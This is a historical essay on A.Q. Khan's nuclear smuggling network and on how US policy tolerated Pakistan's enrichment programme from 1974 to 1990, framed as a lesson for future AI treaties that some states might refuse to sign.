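# The A.Q. Khan network and the cost of tolerating a nuclear holdout

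## The nuclear treaty, the states outside it and the claim to be tested

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who ran the laboratory that enriched the uranium for his country's first atomic bombs. From the late 1980s until 2003, he and his colleagues, along with foreign middlemen and firms, also sold the laboratory's technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. This group is known as the Khan network. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States knew about the Pakistani programme but chose to tolerate it for most of the 1980s because it wanted Pakistan's help in driving the Soviet army out of Afghanistan.

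A holdout is a state that stays outside an agreement and keeps the capability the agreement restricts. Tolerance means continuing normal relations with a holdout, or aid to it, without making it give up the capability. Onward transfer occurs when a restricted capability passes from a holdout, or from someone inside it, to a third party. Khan's sales are the best-known example. Historians of the bomb have argued over the case for two decades. People who want a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence now also have a reason to study it, because some states might refuse to sign.

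### The bargain

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that definition: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out what each class of state gives and gets. Under Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire a bomb, or to seek or receive help in making one. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises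 a right to civil nuclear energy and commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help a non-nuclear state build them. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

The civil half of this exchange is also its weakness, because much of the equipment that makes reactor fuel can make bomb fuel too. *The Strategy of Universal Compliance*, a mid-2000s report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, criticized the treaty for letting a country get to the very edge of a weapon without breaking the rules and then leave without penalty. A country that leaves must give three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that prompted its decision.

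### Who stayed out, and what they owed

Many states stayed out of the treaty in its early years. In a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear programme at the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy, listed France, China and six states with weapons programmes: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. France, China, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa later joined, South Africa after dismantling the six warheads it had built. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, nor has South Sudan, which has no nuclear programme.

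India objected to the treaty on principle, calling it a biased instrument that split the world into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots" (Stimson Center, 2018). Pakistan stayed out because it wanted to match India's bomb and make up for its own weaker conventional army. Israel refused to sign despite American pressure, and in 1969 it reached a secret understanding with the Nixon administration, under which Washington accepted the Israeli weapons and Israel promised not to test or declare them.

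North Korea, by contrast, joined the treaty in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended that notice one day before it would have taken effect, and left in January 2003. It claimed that the 1993 notice still counted, so it had almost none of the waiting period left to serve. Whether the withdrawal was legal is still in dispute, according to *The Four Nuclear Outlier States*, a Council on Foreign Relations background paper from about 2010.

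A treaty binds only the states that join it, so India, Israel and Pakistan broke no treaty duty by building bombs. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that they "broke no covenant". Perkovich (2004), in *Strengthening non-proliferation rules and norms*, spoke of a sovereign "right" to the weapons but held that the three countries' position outside the rules undermines global security. All three missed the treaty's 1967 cut-off, and the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, judged an amendment to admit them as nuclear-weapon states politically infeasible. Without one, they can join only if they disarm first.

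Iran, Libya and North Korea all belonged to the treaty when they bought from the Khan network, so secret purchases for a weapons programme broke their promises, but Pakistan had made no such promise. The middlemen faced only the export controls of whatever country they worked in, which are national rules requiring a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. The Carnegie Endowment found that many of the network's activities broke no existing law.

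A state that stays out of the treaty will not necessarily sell nuclear technology. Miller and Scheinman's *Israel, India, and Pakistan*, published in *Arms Control Today* in December 2003, used France as the counterexample. France joined the NPT only in 1992, but from the start it took part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose exporting states agreed on common limits after India's first test in 1974. France is an imperfect counterexample, because it had earlier supplied Israel's reactor at Dimona. Still, according to the CFR paper, India and Israel also had relatively firm export controls, which leaves Pakistan as the only one of the three holdouts with a large trade in bomb technology. Joining the treaty may matter less than whether a government controls its own laboratories.

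### Why enrichment is the hard step

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The general principles of weapon design have long been public, and Robichaud names these two materials as the limiting factor. Khan dealt mainly in the means of enriching uranium.

Uranium from a mine is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share. It is difficult because the two kinds behave almost identically in chemical reactions. An enrichment plant instead has to use the difference in their weights, which is little more than one per cent, and repeat the process many times.

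A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a cylinder that turns extremely fast. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle becomes very slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves little, so engineers pass the gas through large linked groups of machines called cascades. A full plant can hold thousands of centrifuges.

Power reactors commonly run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons use about 90 per cent, but most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by the time a plant has made ordinary reactor fuel. Natural uranium contains roughly 140 unwanted atoms for each useful one. Enriching it to 4 per cent removes about 116 of them, and going on to 90 per cent removes most of the remaining 24. This is why inspectors worry about enrichment plants that their owners describe as civil, and why Iran's stock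 of uranium at 60 per cent has caused so much alarm.

A country that wants such a plant needs several things, and having one does not supply the others. Drawings show the finished centrifuge, but few workshops can make it. A country can buy finished parts instead, but it then depends on the seller for replacements, because machines that spin this fast break often. The plant also needs uranium as a suitable gas, which comes from a separate industry with its own suppliers and inspectors. Its staff must know how to assemble and balance the machines, link them so that one failure does not wreck the machines around it, and work out why a cascade has stopped performing. People mostly learn this by doing it, or from someone who has.

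The differences also matter for policy, because customs officers can stop a crate of parts or a cylinder of gas but can do much less about drawings, which one person can copy and carry, or an experienced engineer on a plane. The statement that Khan "sold the bomb" to somebody doesn't specify how much the buyer received and how much it still had to do itself.

### Three versions of the claim

People who think the world coped well with its nuclear holdouts may mean any of three things, and Khan's sales bear on each differently.

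The low-count claim, that the number of nuclear-armed states stayed small, is the weakest, and it is true. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts nine: the five recognised states plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s. Robichaud notes that behind the warning was a secret study listing eight candidates for the following decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them built weapons, and one of the four later gave them up. Neither Pakistan nor North Korea was on the list.

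The number of countries interested in the bomb also appears to have fallen. The Carnegie Endowment counted 23 in the 1960s, 19 in the 1980s and ten in 2004. Those figures overstate the decline somewhat, because the first includes countries that were merely discussing a weapon and the later ones do not. A bigger limitation is that a headcount leaves out any state that has bought centrifuges and stopped just short of a weapon.

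The survival claim is that the regime, meaning the treaty together with the inspections and export rules around it, survived its holdouts. Robichaud's essay makes a careful version of this claim. He likens the early NPT to a picket fence, "more signal than barrier", and describes how governments reinforced it after India's 1974 test with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a stronger IAEA and a list of goods that exporters could sell only under safeguards. He writes that these measures "held up surprisingly well", explicitly taking Khan's "sophisticated illicit network" into account.

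This judgement about the controls is much narrower than a claim that nothing went wrong. Robichaud concedes in the same essay that a careful cheater with enough patience is likely to succeed, but he credits the controls with raising the expense, time and risk of building a bomb. His claim can be tested against the Khan case, because a supplier of ready-made centrifuge technology would reduce all three.

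The regime has lasted. Its members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and it now has 191 parties. But in 2026 it is in poor condition. The members' review conference ended in May without agreement for the third time running, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes each deadlock to a single regional issue, which this time was Iran. In 2022 it was Russia's war in Ukraine, which has little to do with holdouts. In 2015 it was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, a dispute largely about Israel's arsenal.

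Iran may also leave the treaty. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported in October 2026 that withdrawal was on the Iranian parliament's agenda, while the foreign ministry said the country would meet its obligations as long as it remained a member. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* (in Russian) reported that Ebrahim Azizi, head of the parliament's security committee, said in November that withdrawal bills were already registered and that deputies would pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave. North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn. Both countries were Khan's customers, so the survival claim cannot be fully separated from what he sold them.

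The strongest version, the no-harm claim, is that the holdouts did no damage beyond the existence of their own arsenals. People seldom assert this outright, but they often assume it when they cite India, Israel and Pakistan as proof that a treaty can live with a few states outside. Miller and Scheinman found something close to it in the George W. Bush administration. They wrote that its officials saw "little connection" between the weapons of the existing nuclear states, including the three holdouts, and what the officials considered the real danger, that "rogue regimes" and terrorists would get the bomb. On their account, American officials had long judged a new arsenal by whether its owner might ever use it against the United States, and by that standard Israel, India and Pakistan were tolerable. That standard leaves out what a holdout might pass on to others. In late 2003, as Miller and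 Scheinman were warning of reported Pakistani transfers to North Korea and perhaps Iran, the Khan network was about to become public.

They also argued that accepting the three does slower damage, by helping those who say that proliferation cannot be contained and by reducing the value of the civil nuclear help that the NPT reserves for countries that gave up the bomb. There is some evidence for this. After the United States agreed in 2008 to open civil nuclear trade with India, a Brazilian diplomat said, in a remark the CFR paper repeats, that the deal had destroyed support for making stricter IAEA inspections compulsory. One diplomat's remark does not settle the matter, and nobody has a good way to measure how much a norm has weakened or to tell which of several causes weakened it.

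The test of the no-harm claim should therefore rely on harms that leave a record. Blaming tolerance is also a narrower charge than blaming Pakistan or Khan, because a harm counts against tolerance only to the extent that a firmer policy could have prevented or reduced it. Three things would count under that condition.

- Capability gained: what a buyer could do after dealing with the network that it could not do before. A working cascade counts for far more than parts that stayed in their crates.
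- Time saved: the years a buyer would otherwise have spent developing the technology itself or finding another seller. Any figure for this is partly a guess, since it depends on a history that did not happen.
- Wars or crises that followed, where the transferred capability was part of what the fighting or the confrontation was about. The war that began with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in February 2026 is a candidate, since President Trump said its aim was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. How much of that programme goes back to Khan is a matter of evidence.

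## 1974 to 1990: Pakistan's programme and the decision to tolerate it

The centrifuges that Khan later sold abroad were based on European designs, which he got access to through his job. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory under contract to the Dutch partner in Urenco. Urenco was the consortium in which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were developing gas centrifuges to make reactor fuel. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of joining. He had no official clearance for the plant, but his employers let him go there many times.

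India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the test peaceful. Pakistan had lost a war to India less than three years earlier. In September Khan wrote to the Pakistani prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his expertise. Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and the G-2, into Dutch, and he had unsupervised access to the documents for sixteen days.

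Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started, because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own work. In October 1975 FDO moved him off enrichment. On 15 December he suddenly left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The list may have been as useful as the blueprints, since he now knew which companies could make the parts.

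In Pakistan, Khan first worked under the national Atomic Energy Commission and quarrelled with it. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory and sole charge of enrichment. Its engineers had working prototypes of the P-1, a centrifuge adapted from a Urenco design, in 1978, and on 4 April that year they enriched uranium for the first time at Kahuta, near Islamabad. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who overthrew Bhutto in 1977, named the laboratory after Khan in 1981. The commission continued to work on the bomb itself, competing with Khan and using its own purchasing agents.

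In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons, and prosecutors dropped the case. Laufer reports that American intelligence officials twice talked the Dutch out of arresting Khan because they wanted to keep watching him.

### A plant bought in pieces

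Pakistan began buying centrifuge equipment in August 1975, four months before Khan came home. S. A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Pakistan then bought from other Dutch firms that Khan knew.

*A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) draws on a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London to describe how the operation worked. Embassies, front companies, false end users and Pakistanis living abroad all bought for the programme, and they paid whatever was needed to close a deal. The study put most of the blame on weak export controls and on the fatalism of the sellers, many of whom reasoned that somebody else would supply Pakistan if they did not. Henk Slebos, a Dutch supplier and lifelong friend of Khan's, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European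 companies. His figure is probably exaggerated, but the scale was clearly large.

Export controls left exporters considerable leeway. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that gets secret American records released, included a 1987 State Department telegram on maraging steel in *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). Maraging steel is a very strong alloy used in fast centrifuges. International controls specifically covered finished tubes of it, but raw bars needed a licence only if the exporter had reason to know they would be used in uranium enrichment. An exporter who did not ask could therefore sell the bars freely.

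American and British diplomats began a secret campaign against these "gray area" purchases in the late 1970s, asking one supplier government after another to stop particular sales (National Security Archive 2011). State Department summaries from 1981 and 1982 show Pakistani agents buying or trying to buy in Belgium, Finland, Japan, Sweden and Turkey. Besides inverters, they wanted metal hemispheres for nuclear explosives, X-ray equipment for testing bomb parts and machines for chopping up spent reactor fuel. American officials believed they could delay the programme this way but did not expect to stop it.

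So almost all the technology came from countries inside the non-proliferation regime. The three Urenco states had signed the NPT before Khan saw the German designs, and so had the five countries on the State Department's list. But Pakistan was outside the treaty, so the IAEA had no right to inspect what Kahuta did with the goods.

### Help from China

Pakistan also had help from a government, China's. Both states were then outside the NPT, which China did not join until 1992. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) summarises Khan's own account of the exchange. By his account, he went to Beijing with the Pakistani delegation to Mao's funeral in September 1976 and briefed senior Chinese nuclear officials on the enrichment technology he had taken from the Netherlands. Pakistan then helped China's lagging enrichment programme and eventually helped to build a plant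 at Hanzhong. In return, China supplied uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. If Khan's account is right, Pakistan was passing on stolen enrichment technology about a decade before its dealings with Iran, to a country that already had the bomb.

The evidence for a Chinese bomb design is better, because it doesn't depend on Khan alone. Laufer writes that Khan acquired the blueprints in the early 1980s, and that they were for a weapon China tested in 1966. *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, a Wilson Center collection, includes a CIA note from June 1982 that refers to new evidence, apparently from British intelligence, of "significant" Chinese help, at least with weapon design. That October an American envoy showed Zia drawings of weapon designs with Chinese features, and Zia denied that they had any basis.

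Khan is also the source of a report that China gave Pakistan weapons-grade uranium. The papers in the Wilson Center's collection mention Chinese help with the design, and one of them, an unconfirmed intelligence report from December 1985, mentions help with producing a weapon. None mentions a gift of uranium.

### From the cut-off of 1979 to the aid package of 1981

The Symington amendment of 1976 already barred American economic and military aid to countries outside the safeguards system that imported enrichment technology. The current version, *Nuclear enrichment transfers* in the U.S. Code, covers any country that has delivered or received such technology since August 1977. The president could waive the ban, but according to a State Department memorandum in the National Security Archive, he had to certify that a cut-off would seriously harm vital American interests and that he had "reliable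 assurances" the country would not develop nuclear weapons or help other nations to do so.

By January 1979 American officials knew enough about Kahuta that their ambassador apparently showed Zia satellite photographs of it, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. Zia would not put the plant under safeguards. *The U.S. and Pakistan at the Crossroads* (Phillips, 1982), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that President Carter's administration cut off aid in April but spared food aid.

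The policy of forcing Pakistan to give up enrichment lasted a few weeks longer. In a cable of 6 June 1979 the State Department told its embassies that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear technology to South Asia had "reached a dead end". The department would go on blocking sensitive exports but no longer thought it possible to reverse the enrichment programme. By September officials were discussing a "no-test/no-transfer" understanding, under which Pakistan would keep Kahuta but not explode a device or pass the technology to anyone else. They sought pressure on Zia from other aid donors but found little support in Europe.

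The United States had already begun to ease its pressure on Pakistan's nuclear programme when the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan at the end of December 1979, although popular accounts often date the change from then. The invasion removed the pressure that remained. On 8 January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States would "set aside" the nuclear issue for the time being and concentrate on strengthening Pakistan. Deng advised the Americans not to mention it to the Pakistanis. Carter offered to waive the sanctions and give Pakistan hundreds of millions of dollars, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts".

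Ronald Reagan's administration offered far more. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the United States had provided $3.2 billion in economic and military aid between 1981 and July 1986, most of it for 40 F-16 fighters. The aid required an exception to the Symington amendment, because nobody could easily certify that Pakistan had given reliable assurances. In December 1981 Congress therefore passed a waiver for Pakistan that ran to September 1987 and required only a presidential finding that aid was in the national interest.

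This shortcut let Pakistan receive American aid without meeting the old test, which included an assurance against helping other nations acquire nuclear weapons. Congress did require that aid stop if Pakistan tested a weapon, and that the president report to Congress on such a country's capability, actions and intentions in making or acquiring a nuclear device. The reporting clause, which is still in the U.S. Code, does not mention selling a device or the means to make one.

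### What officials hoped for and what they feared

*How Do We Make Use of the Zia Visit* (Shultz, 1982) contains most of the officials' reasons for tolerating Pakistan's programme. Secretary of State George Shultz wrote it in November 1982, shortly before Zia visited Washington, to set out the options for Reagan. He had consulted the Pentagon, the CIA and the White House staff.

The first concern was Afghanistan. American support reached the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, and the fighting continued to drain Soviet resources. Shultz added that a break with Pakistan would cast doubt on the administration's promise to stand by its friends. The officials also reasoned that Pakistan wanted the bomb because it feared India, so modern conventional weapons might make it feel safe enough to do without one. State Department intelligence analysts still held this view in February 1984, when they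 wrote that supplying such weapons could be "a positive force against proliferation". Shultz acknowledged a gap in this theory, since the United States was unwilling to guarantee Pakistan against the Indian attack it feared.

The officials thought a cut-off would lose them Afghanistan without restraining the work at Kahuta. The intelligence agencies judged on balance that Zia would choose the bomb over American aid if forced to choose, though some officials disagreed. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes a CIA assessment of September 1985, which predicted that after a cut-off Zia would reduce his help to the resistance and speed up the weapons work, and might even fall from power. British and Australian diplomats expected Pakistan to seek an accommodation over Afghanistan. Officials also worried that India might attack Pakistan's nuclear plants, as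 Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981. In July 1984 the CIA called an Indian strike "a near-term possibility".

US officials knew about the weapons programme. In June 1981 State Department analysts thought Pakistan could probably already build a workable device and lacked only the fissile material. Shultz told Reagan that Pakistan was at "the advanced stage of a nuclear weapons development program" and that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances. He did not expect any of the available options to end the programme completely.

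US officials had also considered the risk that Pakistan would pass nuclear technology to other countries. The June 1979 cable raised the possibility that Pakistan would help other Muslim states to build an "Islamic bomb", and Shultz warned that it might eventually pass nuclear technology or weapons to "unstable Arab countries". The first buyer of the centrifuges was Iran, which is not an Arab country.

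In a dispute over Pakistan's F-16s, American officials risked the onward transfer of American technology to keep their influence over Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pakistan wanted the most advanced American radar warning receiver on the aircraft. The CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, advised against it because he thought the Pakistanis would probably show the device to China despite a written agreement not to. Shultz and others replied that Washington would lose its influence over the nuclear programme if it refused, and the Air Force had to hand the receiver over.

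### What Washington asked of Zia

A ban on passing the technology to others was among the American conditions throughout. Its wording changed, though.

In 1981 Zia assured the Reagan administration that Pakistan would not manufacture nuclear weapons, would "not transfer sensitive nuclear technology", and would not "embarrass" the United States while it was giving aid. The quoted words are from Shultz's summary. Both sides took the last promise to rule out a nuclear test but left unclear what else it covered.

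Reagan repeated the conditions himself on 7 December 1982, when he met Zia alone for about twenty minutes before a larger meeting. The account of what he said has to come from later papers, because the Reagan Library's *Pakistan Reagan/Zia Private Meeting* (1982) lacks the talking points and the record of the conversation, which were still secret when the library released the folder.

In May 1984 the administration put the same points in a "non-paper", an unsigned diplomatic note, for the Pakistani foreign minister. The text survives in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), a memorandum to the White House from Kenneth Adelman, who ran that agency. Under the note the United States "would be obligated to terminate security assistance" if Pakistan did any of the following:

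- assembled or tested a nuclear device
- "transfers technology for such a device"
- violated international safeguards
- reprocessed spent fuel, which yields plutonium, outside safeguards

In September 1984 Reagan added a fifth limit, writing to Zia that enriching uranium above 5 per cent, beyond the level used in ordinary reactor fuel, would have "the same significance" as the other forbidden steps. His letter left out the explicit threat to end aid that Adelman had wanted.

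The obvious intention was to forbid centrifuge sales. But the 1984 wording was narrower than the 1981 assurance, since "technology for such a device" could mean only bomb designs, leaving room for argument over enrichment machinery that a buyer described as civil. There is no sign that either government tested this point. In December 1987 an American arms control official still described the red line as one on "sensitive technology transfers".

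The Americans had to rely on Zia's word and their own intelligence, and they repeatedly caught him lying about weapons work at home. Adelman wrote that Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or more bombs by June 1986, and that when American officials confronted Zia with the evidence he "lied to us again". In August 1987 Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent. Zia laughed this off and said the Americans would have to accept his word. Representative Stephen Solarz had already asked for independent verification during a visit in 1986, but the Pakistanis refused it as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

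Officials argued about how to verify the 5 per cent limit. Adelman's agency proposed a set of technical means in 1987, and the two governments agreed to a meeting of their nuclear officials. The papers published by the National Security Archive and the Wilson Center contain no similar proposal for the ban on transfers. Many files remain secret, so evidence of an intelligence effort to monitor transfers may yet emerge, but any such effort failed. Laufer reports that in the mid-1980s Khan began ordering twice as many centrifuge components as Pakistan needed, and that Western intelligence services, which were watching what came into Pakistan, apparently missed his change from importer to exporter altogether.

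In January 1988 the White House announced that there were "crucial nonproliferation criteria which Pakistan continues to honor". One of these was the ban on transfers, and Khan had reportedly made his first deal with Iran in 1987. Nothing suggests that the officials knew about the deal, but they vouched for Pakistan's compliance without a dependable way to check it.

### The laws of 1985

Congress was losing patience by then, and a smuggling case gave it a cause to take up. In the summer of 1984, customs agents at Houston airport arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to take krytrons, fast electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon, out of the country. He had sought fifty. After a plea bargain, the court only deported him. Burr quotes an official at Adelman's agency who thought that some in the State Department "may have been reluctant to push too hard". The department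 denied it, and its lawyers had pressed for a vigorous prosecution while the case was under way.

Solarz responded with an amendment that Congress passed in August 1985. It required the United States to end economic and military aid to any country that illegally tried to obtain American goods or technology that would contribute significantly to a nuclear explosive. The president could waive the cut-off if he found it contrary to American security.

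The other law of that year began as a much stricter proposal. Senator John Glenn and others wanted the president to certify, as a condition of aid, that Pakistan neither possessed a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. Reagan could not have signed that certification, so the White House backed a weaker text, named after Senator Larry Pressler. It required the president to certify each year that Pakistan "does not possess" a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would "reduce significantly the risk" that it would acquire one.

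The Pressler amendment's sponsors wrote it to let aid continue while Pakistan worked on the bomb, so long as Pakistan did not finish one. It is often remembered as a tough sanction because it later ended the aid.

Certification then depended on what it meant to possess a device. Adelman reminded the White House in June 1986 that the government had defined possession to include having "all the elements" needed to assemble a bomb quickly. Pakistan now had enough uranium, and he could not see a convincing basis for the next certification. A State Department briefing book the following month estimated that Kahuta at full capacity could supply enough uranium for several bombs a year. It nevertheless concluded that Pakistan did not possess a device, and Reagan issued the certification that autumn. Zia could also see that certification depended on Pakistan not having a finished bomb. In 1987 he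 declared that Pakistan could build one whenever it wished.

Neither 1985 law dealt with Pakistan selling technology to third countries. The condition against such sales, the one most relevant to what Khan later did, remained in diplomatic notes and private promises.

### The Pervez case and Richard Barlow

In July 1987 US customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani living in Canada. He had tried to buy beryllium, a metal used in the part that starts a bomb's chain reaction, and maraging steel for centrifuges, and had tried to bribe an official for an export licence. His notebooks mentioned a "procurement manager for nuclear plant". He was acting for Multinational Inc., a Pakistani firm that Washington had already linked to Khan's purchasing network. Its head, Inam ul-Haq, slipped out of the United States just before Pervez's arrest.

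Solarz had written his law for almost exactly this kind of case. Adelman wanted Reagan to apply it and to offer a waiver only if Pakistan stopped smuggling and accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above 5 per cent. State Department officials wanted to wait for the trial. They told Congress that a hasty reaction would weaken Reagan's position with Moscow at a critical stage of the talks on Afghanistan.

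Pakistan's special waiver expired at the end of September, and Congress let it lapse for a time, halting new commitments of aid. On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts. The same day, Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that aid was the best way to dissuade it from getting one. On 15 January 1988 he applied the Solarz amendment and immediately waived it in the interest of "the common defense and security". Congress granted a new Symington waiver for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan had requested.

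Pervez was guilty, but whether he was working for the Pakistani state was disputed. Zia said that no government agency had anything to do with him. Morton Abramowitz, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, told Armacost in a memorandum of 29 December 1987 that the network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding". He reported that the steel was for Khan's laboratory and the beryllium for the Atomic Energy Commission.

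Richard Barlow, a young CIA analyst, helped bring about the arrests and then testified about them to Congress. He has since said that senior officials tried to discredit his evidence. According to his account in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the people who wanted him dismissed included the CIA officers running the covert war in Afghanistan, the State Department's regional office and the former intelligence officer whose job had been to brief Congress on proliferation. He said they were angry that he had engineered the arrests and told Congress too much. He left the CIA for the Pentagon, which dismissed him in 1989 after he objected to what officials were telling Congress about whether the F-16s could carry nuclear bombs. He spent years seeking compensation, and a federal claims court ruled against him in 2002.

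Barlow was right on the substance. Abramowitz had reached the same conclusion about the Pakistani government's role in the purchasing, and Adelman's staff had judged within days of the arrest that the Solarz amendment probably applied. Barlow's charge that officials punished him for saying so depends much more on his own word, and the court's ruling counts against it.

Some also suspect that the State Department warned Pakistan before the arrests, which would explain Inam ul-Haq's escape. Armacost told Zia in August 1987 that the Americans had alerted his government to "an issue here that needed to be addressed urgently". He also said that the department had tried and failed to get information about the customs investigation. The alert could have been a tip-off or another general complaint about smuggling, and the papers released so far do not show which.

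The affair hardened Adelman's position. In 1986 he had believed that Zia would "blink" if a warning had some force, and he had wanted Reagan to halt all military sales during a review. But he had assumed that the United States would not want to end aid and damage its interests in Afghanistan, and he had accepted that it might have to back down. By July 1987 he was recommending that the United States cut off aid under the Solarz amendment, though he meant this as leverage, with the waiver available once Pakistan complied.

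### The last certification

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Zia, who had given most of the promises, had died in a plane crash the previous August. President George H. W. Bush nevertheless certified once more that autumn. He did not certify in October 1990, and American military and economic aid stopped, as the Pressler amendment required.

Mian argues that Washington rediscovered the nuclear programme only once it no longer needed Pakistan against the Soviet Union. The dates fit, and in December 1987 Norman Wulf, the acting head of Adelman's old agency, had already warned that the relationship was unlikely to survive the end of the Afghan war unless Pakistan showed real restraint. But the programme had kept advancing, which made the certificate harder to sign each year regardless of events in Afghanistan.

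Pakistan did not test a weapon while American aid lasted, which the officials could count as a success. But it also did not test for almost eight years after the aid stopped, until India tested again in May 1998, so the aid may have had less to do with its restraint than they believed. The ban on transfers was less successful. By the Pakistani government's own account, parts for P-1 centrifuges went to Iran between 1989 and 1991, so the shipments had begun before Bush ended the aid.

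## 1987 to 1999: sales to Iran and North Korea

Much of what Khan first sold was equipment that Pakistan no longer needed. During the 1980s his laboratory moved from the P-1 centrifuge, which has an aluminium rotor, to the P-2, its version of the German G-2. The P-2's rotor is made of maraging steel and can spin faster, so each machine enriches more uranium. This left the laboratory with a stock of P-1 parts that were still very valuable to a country without centrifuges. The doubled orders of the mid-1980s suggest that Khan was also buying new parts to resell.

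In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Albright and Hinderstein describe how Khan's purchasing operation, which already had suppliers, gradually began to export as well. The two worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that tracks nuclear programmes. In their account, the exports made a profit and gave Khan's foreign collaborators more business, and Khan was also motivated by pan-Islamic feeling and hostility to Western controls.

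The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes some of these collaborators, relying heavily on what one of them, B. S. A. Tahir, told the police. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, took over his family's firm in 1985 and won contracts to sell air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. Through Khan he met the Europeans who were buying centrifuge parts for Pakistan. He named Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and Gotthard Lerch, who had worked for the German vacuum company Leybold Heraeus. He also said that a German engineer, Heinz Mebus, had joined talks about supplying centrifuge designs to Iran as early as 1984 or 1985. Tahir described a loose network with no head or deputy, which made his own role look smaller, but Laufer calls him Khan's chief lieutenant.

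Khan had run enrichment on his own authority since 1976, and programmes under the Ministry of Defence were exempt from the normal export controls, so he didn't need a licence from another department to send equipment abroad. According to a report by Albright's institute, which Dawn summarised in October 2004, members of the network secretly removed parts for about 500 retired P-1s from Pakistan's main centrifuge programme. If anyone outside the laboratory kept an inventory of its old machines, it did not prevent the removal.

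From 1987 the laboratory's staff also published technical papers on centrifuges, with details that the United States and Europe would normally have classified. A 1991 paper explained how to etch grooves around the bottom bearing to hold lubricant. Albright and Hinderstein think the papers may have served as advertising. The papers were among the first hints that Khan would share sensitive technology, and any government could have read them.

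### The offer of 1987

Iran had belonged to the NPT since 1970. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (IAEA, 2007) gives Iran's explanation of how it turned to the black market. By that account, the 1979 revolution left nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion unfulfilled. In the mid-1980s Iran looked for foreign partners to finish its power reactor at Bushehr and for a supplier of a research reactor, but found neither. It then decided to buy enrichment technology illegally. The IAEA declined to say whether the programme's original purpose was civil.

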